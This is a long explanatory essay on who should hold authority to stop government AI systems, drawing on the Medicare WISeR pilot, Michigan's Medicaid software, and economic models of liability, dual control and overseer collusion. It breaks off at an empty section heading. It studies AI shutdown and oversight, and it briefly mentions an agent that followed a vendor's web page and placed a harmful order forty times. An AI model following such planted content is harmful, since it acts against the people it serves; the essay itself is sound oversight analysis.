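# Should the Builders of a Government AI System Hold Authority to Shut It Down?

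## Who builds a government AI system, who runs it and who can stop it

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to review medical claims, check who qualifies for benefits and look for fraud. When these systems make serious mistakes, somebody needs both the means and the authority to stop them. The people who built a system usually understand it best, but they also often have the most to lose when it stops. Whether they should hold that authority, share it or have no part in the decision is a question about institutions as much as about software. Accountants, election officials and safety regulators have long faced similar questions.

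The number of such systems is growing in the United States. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that Florida lawmakers had put an AI check of food-aid eligibility into the state's 2027 budget, and that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on how people file unemployment claims. Part of the push comes from a federal law that brings stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, adding work for agencies already short of time.

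### A Medicare pilot as an example

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. But on January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. Private technology companies review approval requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A doctor can skip the request, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. A licensed clinician must confirm each refusal. The contractor that formally pays or denies the claim follows the company's finding, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the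 government for Congress. Doctors and patients can appeal.

Problems began within weeks. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, described letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. CMS told Virtix Health, the company for Washington State, that it saw "denial patterns that raise questions". The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS to obtain the letters and status reports from the pilot's first three months. In that period, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

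Those figures do not prove that the refusals were wrong. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the first study of the pilot's effects, which compared the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not drop significantly, so the reviews probably caused the fall. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

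Doctors and hospitals were the first to notice the problems. CMS responded with a mild measure, ordering Virtix to submit a corrective plan. CMS acted on missed 72-hour deadlines and made no finding about the accuracy of the company's AI, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The companies had to make the repairs themselves. GAO, university researchers and a group that had to go to court for the records did the checking. WISeR has kept running throughout. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's bill to cut off the pilot's funding stalled.

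### Builder, operator and overseer

Three roles recur in cases like this one. The builder designs, trains or supplies the system, and can be a company or a government's own technical team. The operator is the agency that uses the system in its work. An overseer has the job of checking the system, and is a person or body that neither built nor operates it.

In WISeR, the companies are the builders and CMS is the operator, though the companies also do much of the operator's daily work. Hanson reports that GAO found the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. CMS audits the companies, but it designed the pilot and wants the savings, so it is poorly suited to be the overseer. GAO and the committees of Congress are better suited. EFF uncovered a good deal, but nobody had assigned it to check anything, and it had no power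 to demand changes.

The same company can also build and run a system. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) investigates the software that decides who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The consulting firm Deloitte has run Michigan's system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million, and at least 25 states have hired it to build or run such systems. The article does not describe the software as AI, but a state could easily divide the roles the same way for an AI system. NPR's version of the story, *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026), adds that Deloitte's contracts cover development, maintenance and operations, while Deloitte stresses that the states own the systems. After one disabled woman lost her private insurance, Michigan denied her Medicaid application because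 the system did not register her disability. Deloitte said that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials", and the state health department said that it knew of no widespread fault. She needed an attorney from a disability-rights organisation to get the denial reversed, and the reversal applied only to her.

### The means to stop and the right to stop

Shutdown capability is the technical means to slow, restrict, suspend or stop a system. Shutdown authority is the recognised right to decide on the use of that capability, and it can come from a statute, a contract or an agency's own rules. Different people often hold the two. For example, a benefits director with the authority to halt a system may have no password for it, while a vendor engineer without that authority could halt it in a minute.

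Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, draw a similar distinction for AI development worldwide. They use "Off Switch" for the infrastructure that would let humanity halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and "Halt" for an actual moratorium. They want governments to build the Off Switch before anyone agrees on a Halt. Their Off Switch includes legal and institutional machinery, so it is broader than shutdown capability in the sense used here. A single agency can still follow the same order and settle how to stop a system long before it has a reason to.

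Many agencies may not have assigned anyone the authority to stop their AI systems. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a commentary by the attorney Arthur D. Sidney, argues that federal policy focuses on fairness and transparency and neglects who may pause or override a system in use. Sidney wants a named official who can halt a system without first going through legal, procurement and technical reviews. He also wants records of who approved the system and within what limits, and contracts that guarantee the agency access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene. The commentary doesn't count how many agencies lack these things. Its point about contracts is still sound, because an agency that gives up access to the logs will struggle to justify a stop even if it has the right to order one.

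### Six steps

A shutdown involves more than flipping a switch. It breaks down into six steps, and a different person or body can take each:

1. Detect: somebody notices that the system is causing harm or working outside its purpose.
2. Decide: somebody with authority weighs the harm of running the system against the harm of stopping it, and chooses a measure.
3. Execute: somebody with the capability carries the measure out, for example by cutting off access or sending cases to human staff.
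4. Verify: somebody confirms that the system really has stopped, and that no other process still relies on its output.
5. Review: investigators establish what went wrong and whether the stop was justified.
6. Restore: somebody with authority decides whether the system may return and on what terms, and the agency corrects the wrong decisions already made.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for frontier AI developers, has four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. This finer division helps here because one body should perhaps not take every step. A company that both executes and verifies a stop can report one that never happened without anyone else knowing. The general remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or body can both carry it out and conceal an error or abuse in it.

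Wrongful refusals are hard to detect because they look like correct ones until somebody examines the case, and official statistics can miss them. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that the state has given its staff an AI tool that reads food-aid cases line by line, because states must now pay part of the cost of benefits according to their payment error rate. That rate covers only households in the programme, not eligible families that the state wrongly turned away, so a tool could lower the state's error rate and still harm applicants. A cruder method of detection, which Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, suggested to Axios, is to watch for sharp drops in the number of people found eligible.

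Verification and review depend on evidence, which is easy to lose. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that a response team spend the first six hours securing logs, noting model versions and saving the full sequence of prompts and outputs, before anyone settles on an explanation. When the vendor runs the model, much of that evidence is on the vendor's computers.

### Measures short of a full stop

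An agency or vendor has several options between leaving a system running and shutting it down for good. It can make the system handle fewer cases or work more slowly, restrict one function and leave the others running, suspend the whole system temporarily, or fall back to an older system or human staff. *Deployment Corrections* describes a similar range of measures for AI developers, from blocking particular users, through limiting how often the model can be used and what it can do, to shutting it down. These measures can also be used in sequence. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft advises restricting access and blocking known bad inputs within the first hour, extending the blocks to related cases within a day, and only then repairing the source of the fault.

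Governments have used several of these. In April 2026, CMS held back two of the WISeR services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, while reviews of the others went on, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions no longer routinely suspends benefit claims that its AI fraud detection flags, according to a remark quoted in Big Issue. The software can still flag claims.

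The US Social Security Administration scrapped an anti-fraud algorithm for telephone claims in 2025, soon after launching it. Two senators wrote in a letter quoted by Common Dreams that the tool had flagged two suspicious claims among more than 110,000, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) said that it had slowed claims processing by 25%. The senators were critics of the agency's AI plans, but the agency's decision to drop the tool supports their account. The tool was also easy to shut down because it was new and the agency could return to the process it had used a few weeks earlier.

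Falling back also has drawbacks. About a month before WISeR began, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the launch, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software worked. It told CMS, in a message among EFF's records, that this was "the only path available". No patient loses care under such a fallback, though Medicare may pay for treatment that its rules exclude. The episode also shows that different organizations can hold authority and capability. Only CMS could move the start date, but Innovaccer chose how its system would behave on the day.

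### How the form of supply settles who can stop a system

Who can stop a government AI system depends largely on where the software runs. If the vendor hosts the model on its own computers and the agency sends it cases over a network, the agency can end the service by no longer sending cases, and the vendor can end it by cutting off the agency's access. The vendor can also slow the service or change the model. It can do any of this without the agency's consent unless a contract forbids it, and even then it remains physically able to. Hosting gives the builder the quickest way to stop the system, and for that reason *Deployment Corrections* recommends that frontier developers keep control over access to their models.

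If the government runs a fixed copy of the model on its own network, with no remote link to the vendor and no licence that expires, only the government can switch it off. The vendor can refuse updates and support, but the effect is gradual. *Deployment Corrections* acknowledges that its own restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2. A government that fears interference from its supplier will prefer a fixed copy, and that fear played a part in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The drawback is that the people who know the model best may no longer see how it behaves.

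When a government builds a system in-house, its technical team and the office that uses the system both have access to the controls and answer to the same superior. That superior can order a stop within the hour without consulting a contract. Building in-house also removes the commercial conflict of interest, but a political one remains, because the superior may have promised the system to a minister or a legislature and can tell both groups to keep quiet.

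A government that legally owns a system may still depend on a contractor to repair it. Michigan owns its eligibility system, and Deloitte maintains it. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) reports that states waited for Deloitte to make repairs while people risked losing health care and food. A state in that position could presumably turn the system off, but it would then have no way to process applications and still could not repair the fault by itself.

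### Two ways to get it wrong

A missed stop occurs when a system that should have been shut down keeps running. The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025) recounts that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment-insurance fraud between 2013 and 2015, and that 170,000 people in Rhode Island wrongly lost food assistance after a new system arrived in 2016. Errors on that scale accumulate over months, during which somebody could have intervened.

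A wrongful stop is the opposite failure, in which somebody shuts a system down by mistake, for advantage or to obstruct its lawful use. A vendor might suspend a benefits system during a fee dispute, or an official might halt a fraud check that was embarrassing a political ally. Even an honest mistake can do great harm if people depend on the system. If Michigan's eligibility software were shut down without a fallback, new applicants for health cover and food aid would get no decision.

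If any one of several bodies can stop a system alone, a necessary stop is less likely to be missed, but a wrongful stop is more likely. Dual control, which requires two separate holders to agree to a stop, has the opposite effect. The balance between these risks should therefore depend on the system, especially on how good its fallback is.

### The case for the builder and the case against

The first argument for giving builders shutdown authority is that they know how the system works. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home-care hours, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked". An agency without that knowledge can hardly tell whether a decision results from a fault or from policy. Builders can also act fast in an emergency because their engineers already know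 the system and have access to it. A company that serves many agencies may also spot a fault at one that threatens the others. Some developers have already taken on a version of this role. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt deployment under stated conditions among the elements that developers' policies share.

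The main argument against giving the builder this authority is that it has a financial interest in keeping the system running. WISeR companies earn a share of the spending that their refusals avert. CMS limits this incentive in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, under which a company gets nothing for a refusal overturned on appeal and can have its payments cut for inaccurate or late decisions. EFF found, however, that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company that suspended a tool for refusing too much would therefore lose income. Innovaccer did plan to approve everything, but its software could not yet do the job. A shutdown could also damage the builder's reputation, since it amounts to a public admission of fault and other customers will hear of it. The opposite danger is that a builder could threaten to switch off a system on which a government depends when the contract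 comes up for renewal. Economists have modelled this problem formally, and the threat grows with every year in which the agency lets its older system and its own expertise decay.

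## What economic theory predicts when the builder decides on shutdown

A short calculation shows how a builder's interests can delay a shutdown. Suppose a warning suggests that a government AI system is doing serious damage. Let p be the probability that the warning is right, and H the harm that will follow if it is right and the system keeps running. Let C be the net cost of stopping to everyone affected, the builder included: late payments to claimants, for example, and overtime for the staff who take over. Keeping the system running has an expected cost of p × H, while stopping costs C whether or not the warning was right. Society therefore gains from a stop when

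p > C / H

The builder compares different amounts. It bears only a share of the harm, s, through damages, penalties and lost customers. Stopping costs it L, in lost fees and damage to its reputation. A builder that considers only its own interest stops when

p > L / (s × H)

If a system could cause $10 billion of harm and stopping it would cost $100 million, society should stop it once the probability of harm passes 1%. A builder that would bear 5% of the harm, or $500 million, and lose $50 million by stopping would wait until the probability passes 10%. Between 1% and 10%, the builder keeps running a system that society should stop. At 5%, for instance, the expected harm is $500 million, five times the cost of stopping, but the builder's share of it is only $25 million, half of what it would lose by stopping.

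The builder's threshold divided by society's is L / (s × C), which is the builder's share of the cost of stopping divided by its share of the harm. Here those shares are 50% and 5%, so the builder waits until the probability is ten times society's threshold. If the shares were equal, however small, the builder would stop at the right time. It would stop too early if its share of the harm were larger than its share of the cost.

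This deliberately simple model treats the decision as a single choice, assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm, and leaves out professional conscience, which could make a builder act sooner. It also assumes that the builder has both the capability and the authority to stop the system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 cases. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for systems that act on their own. Incident reports over-represent failures, so the 80% does not estimate how often people miss a stop in general. It does suggest that better incentives would not help in many cases, because nobody was in a position to act on them.

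### Why a builder bears so little of the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists harms to third parties, which economists call externalities, among the reasons AI companies may invest too little in reducing risk. It notes that the incentive to reduce risk is weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a related result in a formal model of firms that give AI agents access to their computer systems. In the model, when customers and partners bear part of the loss from a security breach, a firm never deploys less than the socially best amount.

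Liability is the usual remedy, since it makes the injurer pay for the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who escape liability because nobody sues them from those who escape it because they cannot pay the damages.

Liability is easy to escape when a harm has many causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that placed a harmful order forty times before anyone checked. The causes included a vendor's web page, the search step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the permission to place orders and slow human review. Without a record linking each decision to each action, nobody can divide the blame, and no liability rule can work.

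Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines the limit on what an injurer can pay. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

The effects of limited assets and uncertain liability multiply. If the builder in the example has $2 billion in assets and a one-in-four chance of being held liable, its expected penalty for the $10 billion harm is $500 million, which is the 5% share assumed above.

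### What moves the threshold

Society's threshold stays at 1% in every row of the table below.

| Change to the example | The builder stops when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Liability is certain, but limited to the builder's $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Liability is certain and the builder can pay in full | 0.5% |
| The builder's loss from stopping falls to $5 million | 1% |
| The builder loses nothing by stopping | 0% |

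If liability is certain, most of the gap closes, and the rest remains because the builder's assets are limited. Full liability goes too far, because the builder then bears all of the harm but only half of the cost of stopping, so it would abandon a system whose benefits to the public justified the risk. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) reach a similar conclusion from a model of activities that a regulator can authorise beforehand or withdraw later. They would exempt activities with large benefits to outsiders, because liability would discourage them, and use liability to limit excessive experimentation where those benefits are small.

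The builder's incentive also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability an injurer pays for any harm it causes, and under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence gives an injurer with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes its liability entirely, while under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. Suppose restricting one function would cost the builder $15 million and cut the probability of harm from 4% to 2%. Under strict liability, with the expected penalty of $500 million, the restriction would reduce the builder's expected liability by $10 million, so the builder would not make it. Under a negligence rule that requires the restriction, it would reduce expected liability by $20 million, so the builder would comply. Negligence has no such advantage for a complete stop, which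 removes the risk of harm under both rules.

Insurance can supply money that the builder lacks, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the injurer would never have had to pay. A government could make cover compulsory. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds that this tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful the injurer is, but weakens them when insurers cannot. An insurer of a benefits system would therefore need access to the monitoring records. A government could also require builders to hold a minimum level of assets, but this can keep small firms out of the market.

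Another option is to collect the money beforehand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Liability after an existential disaster is useless because nobody would be left to pay, so the proposed regulator requires a deposit, which a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. A deposit would also help when a vendor goes bankrupt before the victims win their lawsuit.

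A contract could also reduce L by continuing part of the builder's fee during a stop, while the agency investigates. This is cheaper than raising liability to an amount that the builder cannot pay, and the two can be combined. If the builder is certain to be held liable for up to $2 billion and loses $20 million by stopping, the threshold is again 1%. But the contract can only replace fees, and much of a builder's loss may be to its reputation. A builder that loses nothing by stopping will also stop on the slightest suspicion, and it has less reason to build a system that rarely needs stopping.

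None of these measures corrects a mistaken view of the risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that taxes on expected harm fall short when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Even if its stakes were perfectly adjusted, a builder that put the probability of harm at a fifth of its true value would not shut the system down until the true probability reached 5%. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

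Evidence often arrives only once a system is in use, when stopping it has become expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study this problem in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* and identify conditions under which a regulator should commit never to reopen the decision. For an AI system, the cost of stopping rises as the agency retires its old software and reassigns the staff who did the work by hand. If that cost, C, grew from $100 million to $500 million, society's own threshold for shutdown would rise from 1% to 5%, and a builder that had been wrong to keep the system running for a year could then be right to keep it running longer.

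### When the builder gains by stopping

The comparison so far assumes that stopping the system costs the builder money. If the builder gains by stopping, L and the threshold are both negative, so it would stop even a system it knew to be harmless. Suppose the builder would lose $50 million in fees but expected to win $80 million in concessions. Its net loss, L, is minus $30 million, and the probability of harm no longer affects its decision.

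A builder that can shut down an agency's system can usually win concessions just by threatening to do so. Economists use the term hold-up for exploiting another party's dependence in this way. Several vendors may compete for a contract before an agency signs it, but a few years later the agency's records are in one vendor's format. If switching would cost $60 million, that vendor can charge up to $60 million more than a rival without losing the agency. If the agency had kept a working fallback and could switch for $5 million, the vendor could charge at most $5 million more.

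Threats also need to be credible. If a vendor would lose more than it would gain by carrying out a threat, an agency that knows this can refuse the vendor's demands. Vendors with many other customers may be more willing to accept the loss, either because the contract is a small part of their income or because giving in would weaken them in other negotiations.

Measures against missed stops do little to prevent unjustified ones and can make them more likely. Liability for harm done by the running system does not penalize switching off a harmless one. If the vendor is still paid during a stop, it loses less by carrying out a threat to shut the system down. Payment could instead depend on a later finding, by someone other than the vendor, that the warning justified the stop. Penalizing every stop that turned out to be unnecessary would be a mistake, since it would also deter an honest engineer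 with good but incomplete evidence.

### One holder or two

If neither the builder nor anyone else is fully reliable, the government can give shutdown authority to two holders and either let each stop the system alone or require both to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared such arrangements for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it. If the project is a shutdown, requiring both holders to agree creates a hierarchy, and letting either act alone creates a polyarchy.

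Suppose two holders judge independently, and each misses 20% of the cases in which the system should stop and wrongly orders a stop in 5% of the cases in which it should keep running. If either may act alone, a necessary stop fails to happen only when both miss it, which is 4% of the time (20% of 20%). Wrongful stops rise to 9.75% because either holder can cause one. If both must agree, wrongful stops fall to 0.25%, but missed stops rise to 36% because either holder's miss blocks a necessary stop.

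Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) extends the comparison to committees and compares the gain from more evaluation with its cost. With the same error rates, a committee of three in which any two can order a stop would make fewer errors of both kinds than a single holder. But it needs a third competent evaluator and, in an emergency, time to collect two votes.

| Who can order a stop | Missed stops | Wrongful stops |
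|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two, judging independently | 4% | 9.75% |
| Either of two, one copying the other half the time | 12% | 7.4% |
| Both of two, judging independently | 36% | 0.25% |
| Both of two, one copying the other half the time | 28% | 2.6% |
| Any two of three, judging independently | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The better rule depends on how often a stop is needed and how much each mistake costs. With the earlier figures, a missed stop costs $9.9 billion more than a timely one, and a wrongful stop costs $100 million. Letting either holder act is then cheaper if more than about three in every 1,000 reviews involve a system that should be stopped. If the agency has no decent fallback and a stop costs $1 billion, the break-even point rises to about 32 in 1,000.

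The figures also assume that the two holders judge independently. If the second always copies the first, the error rates are the same as with a single holder. If the second copies half the time, half the cases have the single holder's miss rate of 20% and half have the joint rate of 4%, so missed stops under the "either" rule rise from 4% to 12%. Under dual control, the same amount of copying raises wrongful stops from 0.25% to about 2.6%.

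Two people with shutdown authority can make the same mistakes without deliberately copying each other. An overseer who sees only the builder's dashboard will miss whatever it leaves out, and two reviewers with the same training may accept the same bad explanation. Each person may also look less carefully because the other is there. If that raised each person's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the two together would miss about as many cases as one careful person.

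Perez describes a case with many more than two holders. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Perez doesn't establish why nobody pressed the button. People who see others walk past may conclude that nothing needs doing, in which case adding potential holders hardly improves the chance that someone will act.

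A builder with a financial interest fits this comparison poorly, because its mistakes are not random. In the earlier example, the builder waits for a probability of 10%. Suppose the overseer would stop the system at 1%. If both must agree, the builder can block a shutdown until the probability reaches 10%. If either may act alone, the overseer can stop the system at 1%, but the builder can still use its power to shut the system down as leverage. A government worried about both problems could let the overseer stop the system alone but require the builder to get the overseer's consent. The builder then couldn't act as quickly in an emergency, unless the rule let it suspend the system briefly on its own.

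### When the builder can buy silence

An overseer can understand a danger and still fail to report it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modelled collusion in an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. One of his examples is a government, its defence department and a defence contractor.

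Tirole imagines a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces. If the employer can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, since the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the two can exchange hidden favours and the worker's pay depends on the report, they can agree to under-report the faults and share the gain. In the extreme case, where the employer observes nothing except delivery, the reports are worthless and there is no point in employing the engineer.

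*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published 1991) applies the idea to a regulated firm, the agency that supervises it, and Congress. The agency sometimes learns that the firm's costs are low, and the firm profits if Congress doesn't find out. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown, except that the hidden fact is the danger instead of the cost.

Let R be what the overseer gains by reporting honestly instead of staying silent, and B what the builder gains from the silence. Favours are inefficient, so giving the overseer something worth $1 costs the builder $(1 + k). To buy silence, the builder must make up for the lost R, which costs it (1 + k) × R. The bargain is not worth making if

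(1 + k) × R ≥ B

This is the collusion-proofness condition. In the running example, suppose the overseer discovers that the probability of harm is 4%. Reporting this would lead to a stop and cost the builder $50 million. If the overseer stays silent, the builder's expected liability is 4% of $500 million, or $20 million, so silence saves it $30 million, which is B. If favours cost the builder twice what they are worth to the overseer, k is 1, and honest reporting must be worth at least $15 million to the overseer to prevent collusion. Civil servants do not earn bonuses of that size. For an overseer on a fixed salary, R is zero apart from conscience and the fear of discovery, so a modest favour could be enough to secure silence.

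Cash bribes are uncommon, according to Laffont and Tirole. They put more weight on the hope of a later job with the firm, and also mention personal friendships, the firm holding back public criticism, and contributions to politicians who have influence over the agency. Criminal penalties and limits on later employment make such favours more expensive, which raises k. If k rose to 9, the necessary reward in the example would fall to $3 million. However, Laffont and Tirole note that employment limits have serious drawbacks where an industry's expertise is scarce, and AI expertise is scarce. In an earlier paper, Tirole also suggests keeping relationships short, because collusion is easier to sustain between people who deal with each other for years. Rotating overseers is harder to justify when each one needs a year to learn the system.

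Laffont and Tirole mainly conclude that the organisation should reduce the stakes. In their model, Congress weakens the firm's incentive scheme so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence. An agency buying AI can do much the same by continuing to pay part of the builder's fee while the system is stopped. If the builder's loss fell from $50 million to $25 million, its gain from silence would fall to $5 million and the necessary reward to $2.5 million. Paying a company a share of the money its refusals save, as Medicare's WISeR pilot does, increases the stakes.

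Fixed rules are a more drastic way to do this. In Laffont and Tirole's model, if Congress can shut down any high-cost firm, a low-cost firm gains nothing by pretending to have high costs, and the agency has no valuable secret to sell. The stronger the interest groups, the more attractive this policy becomes compared with keeping every firm open. An AI contract could similarly require suspension whenever, say, appeals overturn more than a set proportion of refusals. Such a rule would stop some systems that a good judge would leave running, and it works only if someone other than the builder produces the figures.

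The model also predicts that influence will be lopsided, because an overseer's power lies in withholding information and only groups that want it withheld can profit from buying the overseer's silence. People whom a system has wrongly refused want the facts to come out, so they gain nothing from that silence. An operator that promised savings may want it as much as the builder does. Laffont and Tirole find that such pressures can add up instead of cancelling out.

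A supervisor may collude before there is anything to report. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not monitoring at all. A reward for reporting problems cannot by itself rule this out, though they find that the principal can ignore the danger in some cases where supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In other cases, the principal may need evidence that the supervisor monitored.

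These models of silence assume hard evidence, which the overseer can hide but cannot invent. A log of wrongful refusals is close to hard evidence. An estimate that a system has a 4% chance of causing a disaster is much softer, and an overseer who can exaggerate it may be able to demand favours in return for not raising a false alarm. Laboratory experiments have tested some predictions about inspectors, and the history of safety regulation includes cases of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

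### When the overseer does not understand the system

Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency, unlike Congress, has the time, resources and expertise to investigate the firm, but that it finds the truth only with a certain probability, which depends on its budget. If that probability is 30% for an AI overseer, it will leave 70% of dangers unreported even if it is perfectly honest and the builder bribes no one. Outsiders cannot tell ignorance from collusion, because the overseer reports that it found nothing in both cases. Rewarding honesty has little effect when the overseer has not found the danger. Giving it money for engineers and access to the system would do more.

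Arkansas was in this position with its home-care algorithm. Suppose such an overseer misses 80% of necessary stops and wrongly orders a stop in 20% of other cases, and shares authority with a competent holder whose rates are 20% and 5%, as before. If both must agree, they miss 84% of necessary stops. If either may act, missed stops fall only from the competent holder's 20% to 16%, while wrongful stops rise from 5% to 24%. Adding a second holder can therefore do more harm than good.

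*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) gives an agency without expertise a reason not to leave the shutdown decision to the builder. The paper studies a principal who must decide when to act and depends on an agent who knows more but has a bias about timing. One example is a company's headquarters deciding when to shut down an underperforming division. Keeping authority normally has a drawback, because a biased agent may distort its advice to influence the decision. But when the agent prefers to act late, it often reveals everything it knows, and the principal does best to keep the authority and ask for advice. The 2015 version of the paper concludes that it is never optimal to delegate decisions such as plant closures.

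A builder that waits for a probability of 10% instead of 1% has this kind of bias, so the result supports having the agency consult the builder but make the decision itself. But the agency must know which way the builder leans. If the builder prefers to stop early, perhaps because it fears for its reputation, Grenadier and colleagues find that delegation can be best as long as the bias is small. A vendor that wants to stop the system to win a better contract also prefers to stop early, but its bias is unlikely to be small.

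## Experiments on inspectors, shared decisions and commitment to one's own project

In Tirole's model, an inspector's reports lose their value when the inspected party can secretly reward silence. Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offered a chance to test this outside a laboratory. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules bar an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

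In a two-year trial run with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
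- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant within its legal limit. Auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

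The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. But the improvement was incomplete, because auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

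The plants themselves then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group widen the difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

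Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the design cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and the accuracy bonus. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus helped, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take money from the plant without re-measurement, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment. A government that paid an AI auditor from public funds but let the vendor choose the auditor could not count on getting the same result as in Gujarat.

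### Bias without bribery

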